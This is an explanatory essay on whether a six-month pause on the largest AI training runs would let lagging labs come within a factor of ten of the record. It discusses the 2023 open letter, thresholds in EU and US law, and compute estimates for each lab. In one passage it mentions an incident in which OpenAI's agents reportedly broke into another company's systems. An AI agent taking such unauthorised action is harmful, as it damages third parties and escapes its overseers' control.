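# Whether a Six-Month Pause on Large AI Training Runs Lets Lagging Labs Catch Up

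## What the question asks and where it came from

The question is whether a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs would let lagging labs come within a factor of ten of the biggest run by a given date. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. Its size, measured in arithmetic operations, is commonly used to judge how far one lab is ahead of another. People have argued over such a pause since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for one in an open letter.

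If the leading AI lab pauses large training runs for six months while others continue, the gap may shrink by less than six months of progress. The leader keeps its chips, staff and ideas. Its engineers can spend the pause improving data and methods while new chips arrive, and the run they start afterwards may be larger than the one they postponed. A lab further back may be short of chips rather than time, and the leader's pause does little about that. The result also depends on when the gap is measured. A lab could be within a factor of ten of the leader's largest run on the last day of the pause and fall out of that range a few months later, once the leader has finished a larger one.

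### Training runs, FLOP and factors of ten

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, chips run the model on a piece of text, compute how far off its prediction was, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

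All of this comes down to additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into it. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second. That is a speed, and training compute is a total, so the two relate as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres.)

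There are two usual ways to estimate the total. Someone who knows the model can multiply:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six stands for about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, multiplying six by both numbers gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 3 followed by 25 zeros. Another method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, also come to about 3 × 10²⁵. Both examples are invented, but real estimates are calculated the same way.

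Runs differ so much in size that forecasters compare them in powers of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the compute gap between two labs is the base-10 logarithm of the larger run divided by the smaller:

compute gap = log₁₀ (largest run ÷ lagging lab's largest run)

Suppose the 10,000-chip run is the record, and another lab trains for the same 90 days on 1,000 of the same chips. It uses a tenth of the compute, so the gap is 1, exactly at the threshold. To match the record, it would need ten times as many chips or 900 days of training. A gap of 2 means a hundredfold difference, and a gap of 0.3 means a twofold one. "Within a factor of ten" is a generous standard, since a lab can meet it while the leader's best run is still nine times as large.

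Labs train a model in stages, and a pause can apply to one stage but not another. In pretraining, the first stage and the one described above, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that pretraining alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The lab then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts answers or tasks, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Amodei described human experts giving the scores, but for mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead.

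This later training has become a large undertaking. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed down in August 2026, it kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold (RL is reinforcement learning) but continued smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The phrase "a pause on training" therefore doesn't specify which kind of training stops. A lab that pauses only pretraining or only reinforcement learning can continue the other, for example by putting off pretraining its next model while improving the current one with reinforcement learning.

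### The letter of March 2023

The six-month proposal comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI. The letter stated explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

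Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed by the first day of press coverage, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 31,000.

The letter's request did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This would replace a vague comparison between models with a number that someone could check, at least in principle, though the letter does not explain how.

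The signatories also asked labs to pause only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. A lab that was well behind GPT-4 in March 2023 could have trained a model up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause, though no complying lab could have gone past it. So the proposal allowed some catching up, whether or not its supporters thought of it that way.

### The objection that rivals would catch up

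Critics almost immediately objected to the pause's competitive effect. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed it "because it will simply benefit China", according to the headline of Prakash (2023), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt wanted technology leaders to agree on guardrails instead, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*.

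*On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions from the first days, including a similar warning from the economist Tyler Cowen about losing to China. Other critics feared that a pause would let OpenAI's rivals closer to home catch up. The same collection includes the opposite complaint, that a pause enforced by governments would lock in the current winners. The two fears are compatible because they concern different kinds of pause. Labs that are behind gain ground if only the leaders stop, but if a government holds every lab to the same limit, nobody can overtake, and the richest labs still have their money and chips when the limit ends.

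The institute responded to the worry about other countries by saying, "A six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" Its staff gave no calculation and did not say how far behind the others were, how fast they were moving, or what would count as having caught up. They added that nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, but this addresses whether a lead is worth having, not whether it would survive six months.

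Schmidt's objection and the institute's reply can both be true, because a rival can benefit from a pause and still be behind when it ends. Schmidt was talking about whether a pause helps rivals, and the institute about how much. Settling how much it helps requires first measuring how far behind the rivals are.

thezvi defended the institute's position more fully, arguing that OpenAI and Google would not lose their leads "in any serious way" over six months. During the pause, thezvi reasoned, the labs could keep gathering data, including from their users, keep refining their fine-tuning and other techniques, and use the idle chips to improve GPT-4. They could then train GPT-5 half a year late and get a model that was "(almost?) six months of progress more powerful" than the one they had postponed.

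That is a sensible account of the mechanism, but it includes no measurement, and its conclusion depends mostly on the word "almost", with its question mark. If a paused lab regains nearly all the lost ground, the pause barely changes the gap once training has resumed, but if it regains half, the labs behind keep three months. Thezvi acknowledged that a longer pause would be different, and that it was not clear that OpenAI held a lead in what mattered in the long run. Thezvi's fallback argument was that a lead which six months could damage had not been worth much anyway. This is weaker than it sounds, because every lead in this industry is a matter of months, and the argument would imply that none of them is worth much.

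Another objection was that a pause would create an overhang, in which chips and methods accumulate while training is on hold and the first big run afterwards produces a sudden jump in capability. Critics raised this as a safety problem. An overhang would mostly help the leading lab, rather than those trying to catch up, because the leader usually has the most chips waiting. Thezvi took the concern seriously for long pauses but thought it mattered little for a six-month one.

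The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the signatories had picked six months and not six weeks or six years. The best answer thezvi could offer was that six weeks is too short to accomplish anything and nobody would agree to six years. That is a reasonable way to choose a period for an open letter, but it means the figure has no particular connection to the size of any lab's lead.

### What happened afterwards

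No such pause followed. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who led the effort as the institute's president, said half a year later that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss slowing down. In the same interview, published as *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he called the US-China problem "overhyped" and pointed out that China had cracked down on its own technology companies harder than America had. So neither Schmidt's prediction nor the institute's was tested, and anyone judging them has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how quickly other labs matched GPT-4 without a pause.

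In that interview, Tegmark also said that labs were making up for "incredibly lousy software" with far more hardware than the job requires. If so, a lab with better methods could match the leader's model on much less compute, catching up in capability while its compute gap stayed as wide as ever. A lab can also do an enormous training run and get a mediocre model. In 2023 the institute could treat compute as a stand-in for power because it needed only a rough line between GPT-4 and whatever came next. A forecast of which labs catch up needs separate answers for compute and capability.

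The question has become relevant again because the leading labs have begun to slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The heads of both companies now call for slower progress, but Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) still rejects an outright pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a six-month pause would last about as long as many of these leads.

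### The steps of the estimate

A forecaster can replace the assertions of 2023 with an estimate by working in this order:

1. Define catching up, for compute and for capability, and decide which training the pause stops and above what size.
2. Measure the largest run so far and each lab's distance from it in powers of ten.
3. Calculate how much of a tenfold gap six months would close if the leader stood still and the others kept their usual pace.
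4. Take off whatever the paused lab wins back after it resumes.
5. Check whether the others really would keep their usual pace, given that they learn from the leader and may slow down when it does.
6. Establish which labs the pause binds, and what those outside it stand to gain.
7. Turn all this into a probability for a stated date.

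## Defining catch-up, the pause and the compute threshold

In 2023, researchers funded by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy wrote several hundred forecasting questions about AI. One was whether OpenAI or DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would announce by the end of 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models in September 2026, but careful judges who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether that makes the answer yes. The question was about the size of training runs, while the pause covered OpenAI's most advanced models, which may not be its largest.

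A question about catching up can go wrong in the same way, and in more places, because it has to specify what counts as catching up, which record to compare against and when, what the pause stops, and who supplies the numbers when labs keep them secret.

### What counts as catching up

The tenfold definition is about size alone. Researchers in 2023 used an even looser definition, calling a lab "leading" if, within the last two years, it had done a run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. That suited them because many of their questions were about whether leading labs had safety teams or allowed audits, and it makes sense to include many labs when asking that. Their definition would be nearly useless here, since a lab that starts 50 times behind would have "caught up" before the pause began.

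Catch-up can instead be defined by what the labs' models can do. This requires a common scale, because labs report different tests and models soon reach the top score on the older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that puts models and tests on one numerical scale, even when two models never took the same test. Two labs could then be considered level if their best models' scores differ by less than a stated margin.

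Which lab is ahead can depend on whether one compares the size of their models or their capability. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that view, OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in size at that point but behind it in coding ability.

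"Capability" also needs a definition. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, which its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. GPT-4.5 scored 137, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 133 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140, so on this broader measure the bigger model, GPT-4.5, was slightly better than Claude 3.6 Sonnet after all. Within a few months, Anthropic was ahead, behind or level, depending on the scale and the margin used.

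Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If both are right, some of the most capable models used less than about a tenth of the compute of the largest runs. A definition based on training compute would then class Anthropic as a lagging lab if it considered only those models.

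That conclusion about the company would be premature, though, because McCandlish said "most". A reader replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest Claude models could still be above 10²⁶. One such run could put Anthropic back within a factor of ten.

A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured in months in two ways, which are easy to confuse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In Gan's model, a follower with a calendar lag of six months needs twelve months to draw level.

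The reason is that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out. The closer it gets, the less there is left to pick up. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that borrowing closes each month, and u is the ratio of borrowing to own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time fit together when u is about 3.9, which makes δ about 0.13. With those values, a six-month halt closes roughly 69% of the capability gap. A judge who went by the calendar lag would expect the follower to draw level on the last day of the pause, when in the model it still has almost a third of the distance to go.

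Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Because Gan fitted the model to those figures, it explains how the catch-up time could be twice the lag but doesn't show that it is. The catch-up time also depends on the date. When both sides pause in Gan's model while their chips keep accumulating, it drops from 12 months to 8.6 after a year, although the capability gap hasn't changed.

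Another measure is the number of labs near the frontier, whichever labs they are. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a pause makes the field more crowded, but it can miss catch-up, because the number stays the same if one lab enters the range while another drops out.

### Dates, records and secret figures

Even with the tenfold definition settled, small changes in wording can reverse the answer. Suppose that on 1 January the record is 10²⁷ FLOP and the leading lab begins a six-month pause. Lab B's largest run is 6 × 10²⁵, about 17 times smaller. B finishes a run of 2 × 10²⁶ in May, and another lagging lab, C, reaches 8 × 10²⁵ in June. The leader resumes in July and finishes a run of 3 × 10²⁷ in October. The question closes on 31 December.

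| Wording | How far behind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A lagging lab is within tenfold of the record on 31 December | B: 15 times | No |
| A lagging lab comes within tenfold at any time in the year | B: 5 times, in May | Yes |
| On 31 December, a lagging lab has a run that was within tenfold of the record when the lab trained it | B: 5 times | Yes |
| Two lagging labs come within tenfold at any time in the year | B: 5 times; C: 12.5 times | No |

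The best wording depends on why someone is asking. "At any time" suits someone who fears what a rival might do during the pause. If the question is whether the leader keeps its lead, catch-up should mean a gap of under tenfold on a fixed date some months after training resumes, so that the leader's next run can count.

The present record is the better standard for judging whether a lab has caught up. Comparing a run with the record at the time of training, as researchers did in 2023, credits a lab for something it once achieved. In the example, that comparison lets B keep its status through December even though the leader has pulled away again, and under the two-year rule B could keep it well into the year after next.

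The question also needs a rule for which labs qualify. If any lab other than the leader counts, a lab that was only three times behind all along makes the answer yes from the start, regardless of the pause. The simplest fix is to count only labs that were more than ten times behind when the pause began. A judge also needs to know how many such labs must catch up, because requiring one is a much easier test than requiring three, and the plural "lagging labs" doesn't specify a number.

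Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged, according to IT之家, so anyone judging whether a lab has caught up will often have to rely on an outsider's estimate. Suppose the 2 × 10²⁶ for B in the example is such an estimate. If the true figure was twice that, 4 × 10²⁶, B was only 7.5 times behind in December, and the first answer in the table changes to yes.

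In 2023, researchers proposed that a panel, called a "resolution council", give its best judgement when no public record settles a question. Forecasters would then be partly predicting the panel's judgement, but that is better than a question nobody can settle. A simpler arrangement is to name a public database in advance, use its central estimate on a set date, and call on a panel only if the database has no entry.

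Each operation counts as one FLOP toward the compute threshold, however many digits its numbers have. Chips can do many more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a lab that switches to them can record a much larger run on the same chips, and the whole increase counts.

### Catching up because of the pause

A lab that comes within a factor of ten during a pause might have done so anyway. To determine whether the pause *lets* it catch up, we have to compare the gap with what it would have been without a pause.

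The 2023 list includes a question of just this kind about governments. If the United States capped training compute in 2025, how many orders of magnitude would it fall behind China by 2030? Let X₁ and Y₁ be the base-10 logarithms of the largest American and Chinese runs in 2030 with the cap, and X₂ and Y₂ the same figures without it. The American lead is then

with the cap: Δ₁ = X₁ − Y₁

without the cap: Δ₂ = X₂ − Y₂

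and the effect of the cap is the difference between these two differences:

Δ₁ − Δ₂ = (X₁ − Y₁) − (X₂ − Y₂)

Suppose that without a cap the largest American run would be 10^28.5 FLOP and the largest Chinese run 10^27.3, a lead of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about sixteenfold. Suppose that with the cap the runs would be 10^27.9 and 10^27.2 FLOP, a lead of 0.7, or about fivefold. The effect of the cap is then 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 orders of magnitude. The American lead shrinks by roughly a factor of three, which in this example is enough to bring China within tenfold.

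The researchers described the result as the lead that America loses, but their formula, Δ₁ − Δ₂, makes a loss negative. Reversing the subtraction to Δ₂ − Δ₁ would make it positive. Because of this small slip, two forecasters who read the question differently could give answers with opposite signs while agreeing completely.

The formula can also be written as (Y₂ − Y₁) − (X₂ − X₁), which is what China loses under the cap minus what America loses. With the numbers above, that is 0.1 − 0.6, again −0.5. The cap may slow China too, and if China lost as much as America, the effect would be zero however strict the cap.

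A simple before-and-after comparison would mismeasure the cap's effect, because the lead might have changed anyway. Suppose the American lead was 1.5 orders of magnitude when the cap began and then shrank to 0.7, but would have shrunk to 1.2 without the cap. The comparison would attribute the whole drop of 0.8 to the cap, which caused only 0.5 of it.

All of this applies to a six-month pause, with the leading lab in America's place and the lagging lab in China's. Only one of the two worlds will happen, so a judge can look up two of the four numbers but has to estimate the others. The researchers thought their question worked better as an estimation exercise than as a forecasting question. A practical alternative is to ask how large the gap will be on a given date if the pause happens, and how large it will be if the pause doesn't happen. The difference between the two answers is only a rough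 guide to the pause's effect. For instance, labs may pause because of a frightening accident, which could also slow their rivals independently of the pause.

### What the pause stops

"A six-month pause" could mean that only the leading lab stops, that every lab above some size stops, or that the labs of one country stop. The definition has to specify which, and what happens to runs already in progress. If the pause only forbids starting new runs, the leader can finish a half-done run and set a new record during the pause.

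The definition of the pause also has to say what the paused labs may continue to do, which could be a great deal if the pause covers only the largest runs. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at all three. Much of the rest went to experiments. A pause that exempts "small experiments" may therefore exempt most of a lab's research and development compute.

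In the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines a stop to frontier training in which teams can still adjust existing models. Guthmann tentatively suggests allowing them one hundredth of a model's original training compute per year. For a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, that would be 10²⁵ FLOP a year, which is as large as the training runs that European law singles out for extra duties.

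Since a lab can delay pretraining and continue reinforcement learning, the safest rule is to count the compute from every stage of a model's training. McCandlish's figure for Claude seems to follow this rule. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning.

Some proposed slowdowns wouldn't stop a training run. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). California's governor has recommended that the state be able to cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Either measure could delay a leading lab by months. Forecasters who count these measures as pauses are answering a different question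 from those who count only halted runs. The same is true of forecasters who count Anthropic's six-week delay, which applied to the pretraining of a single model.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A pause on "large" training runs needs a compute threshold, and policymakers could reuse one of the two in existing laws. Those laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety information, but none of them prohibits training.

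The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. The figure dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Amendments to the Act have since come into force, but those described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* concern matters such as AI in machinery.

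American state law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as much. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It combines the compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The law was still in force in November, when Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined the choices California faces in implementing it in *Trust but Verify*. The governor's stronger proposals are not yet law.

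New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, also has a compute threshold of 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as now largely identical in scope.

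Anyone drafting a pause can learn from what these laws count. California counts the compute for fine-tuning and later modifications along with the original training, while New York's original bill had a clause on distillation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can give a lagging lab a lot of capability with very little compute, so a pause that ignores it leaves labs free to use it.

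A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. It also forecasts that each year will add more such models than the year before. A rule written for a handful of companies could eventually cover dozens of developers.

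A relative threshold instead rises with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning also counted models within one order of magnitude of that record, and their median forecast is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Their count applies the tenfold definition of catch-up to models, using the record at the time each was trained. So even without a pause, new models should keep coming within range at a steady rate. Several may come from the same lab, so the figure doesn't show how many labs are in range, but it is a good reason to exclude labs that were already in range when the pause began.

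These forecasts were made in April 2025 and extrapolate the growth of training runs. If other labs have also learned to build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the counts for the fixed thresholds could be too high.

If a pause sets its threshold at a tenth of the record training run, a lab can't tell whether its next run would exceed the threshold unless it knows the record, which its rivals keep secret. With a fixed threshold, each lab only needs to know its own compute. The level of that threshold determines how far a lagging lab can grow, as GPT-4's level did in the 2023 letter.

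### The case against counting compute

The main objection to any compute threshold is that it measures the wrong thing. Regulators adopted compute thresholds because, for years, more pretraining compute led fairly predictably to more capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points to growing evidence that this period is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. A threshold of 10²⁶ can miss some very capable models. McCandlish, from inside a leading lab, made much the same objection, saying, according to IT之家, that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside the scope of regulation.

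A fixed threshold also gives labs a reason to stay just below it. Brookings notes the worry that companies might keep their runs slightly under 10²⁶ to avoid the law. The incentive would be stronger in a pause, because crossing the threshold would mean stopping work rather than completing paperwork.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that labs agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not cross these limits until they were better able to understand and monitor what their models do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models are below 0.8. Perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI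 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a much better guide than compute alone. METR evaluates AI models.

But perplexity also misses some gains in capability. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning, which has made models much more capable, doesn't lower it. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower, and therefore better, pretraining score than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 is well ahead on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A pause with a threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. thezvi also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, hardly differ on perplexity. A lab that had only matched GPT-4's pretraining would therefore seem to have caught up with GPT-5.2.

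Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a lab knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. A threshold also keeps the burden on the few companies that can afford huge runs. Kumar and Manning therefore treat compute as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. McCandlish's own remedy was to keep the compute threshold but lower it to 10²⁵, and to consider capabilities as well. Sacks objects that a threshold that low would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest labs.

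How much the objection matters depends on which kind of catch-up is at issue. It does little damage to a question about the compute gap, where compute is the thing being compared and a line in FLOP is the natural choice. For a question about capability it is close to fatal, because a lab could overtake the leader without ever crossing the line. That is a good reason to write two questions. The one about compute could read:

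Suppose that for six months from 1 January, the lab with the largest completed training run neither starts nor continues any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together. By 31 December, will at least one lab whose largest completed run was less than a tenth of the record on 1 January have completed a run at least a tenth as large as the record on 31 December? The compute figures are the central estimates in a named public database as of the following 31 January. Where the database has no estimate, a named panel of three decides by majority.

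The question about capability can use the same dates and panel. Scores on a named index would replace the last comparison, and labs within a stated number of points would count as level. Any lab further behind than that on 1 January would be included.

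## Measuring the largest training run and each lab's distance from it

The obvious choice for the public database in those questions is Epoch AI's, which covers more than 3,200 AI systems. As of September 2026, the largest known training run it listed was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released in July 2025. Labs have released many models since Grok 4, mostly without disclosing their training compute, so the true record is probably higher, though outsiders can only guess by how much.

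A lab's distance from the largest training run depends on estimates of the size of that run and of the lab's own largest run, and each estimate can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

### Estimates from parameters and tokens

Meta published the figures needed for the 6 × parameters × tokens formula for its model Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

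6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

When a lab publishes neither its model's parameter count nor the number of training tokens, outsiders have to guess both. Suppose they guess 300 to 600 billion parameters and 10 to 20 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run used between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A middle estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even though both guesses were reasonable.

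Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token (the "A22B" in its name). With 36 trillion training tokens, that gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 235 billion would give 5.1 × 10²⁵, which is more than ten times too high.

### Estimates from chips and time

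The uncertain part of the chip-based method is usually utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. GPT-4 is a good example. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, the total is

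25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 × 10⁶ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This again matches Epoch AI's figure, but the utilisation is an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allowed for 15% to 35% when estimating the cost of pretraining at two Chinese labs. That range puts the GPT-4 total between about 1 × 10²⁵ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it is a little low for GPT-4 because the Chinese labs' chips have slower connections. The number format also matters, because the chip considered in the paper is about one and a half times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who is wrong about both utilisation and format can therefore be off by a factor of three and a half, even with the right number of chips and days.

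### Estimates from test scores

For some models, outsiders know neither the parameter and token counts nor the number of chips and the length of training. The training cost, if a lab hints at it, may still allow a rough estimate of compute. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

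When a lab doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to training compute in models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would typically produce the model's score. Its estimate is the median across several tests. Epoch checked the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

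The method also has a bias that matters more here than the scatter. It assumes that models with equal scores took equal compute, so if a lab has found a more efficient way to train, the method will overestimate the size of its run. The estimates therefore can't show whether a lab is ahead in capability but behind in compute, because they infer compute from capability.

Epoch AI labels its database records by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within 30. A "Likely" estimate can therefore be off by as much as the tenfold gap in question.

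### The largest known run of each lab

For each of the main American and Chinese labs, the table lists the largest training run with a numerical estimate and its distance from Grok 4. Most figures come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which ends in September 2025. The figure for Claude Opus 4 and the confidence labels come from an older Epoch AI list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, whose labels differ slightly from the database's. That list omits Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max because they are too recent, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 because they are too small.

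| Lab | Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | No label | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Low precision | 0.38 (2.4 times) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 0.52 (3.3 times) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | Apr 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | High precision | 0.98 (9.6 times) |
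| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 1.00 (10 times) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-4-Plus | Aug 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | 1.14 (14 times) |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | Oct 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High precision | 1.30 (20 times) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No label | 1.52 (33 times) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No label | 2.10 (125 times) |
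| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No label | 2.22 (167 times) |

Each gap compares two estimates, so errors in either one affect it. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the gap could be off by a factor of nine at worst. The two errors will seldom both be that large and in opposite directions, so a fairer allowance, treating them as independent, is a factor of about 4.7, or 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. With that allowance, a measured gap below about 0.3 on that scale is safely inside tenfold, and one above about 1.7 is safely outside. Most gaps in the table lie between those values, so other evidence is needed to judge whether they are inside tenfold.

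DeepSeek and Moonshot were clearly outside in 2025. Their runs were more than a hundred times smaller than Grok 4's, and both labs published their parameter and token counts, so there is little room for error in estimating the size of their runs.

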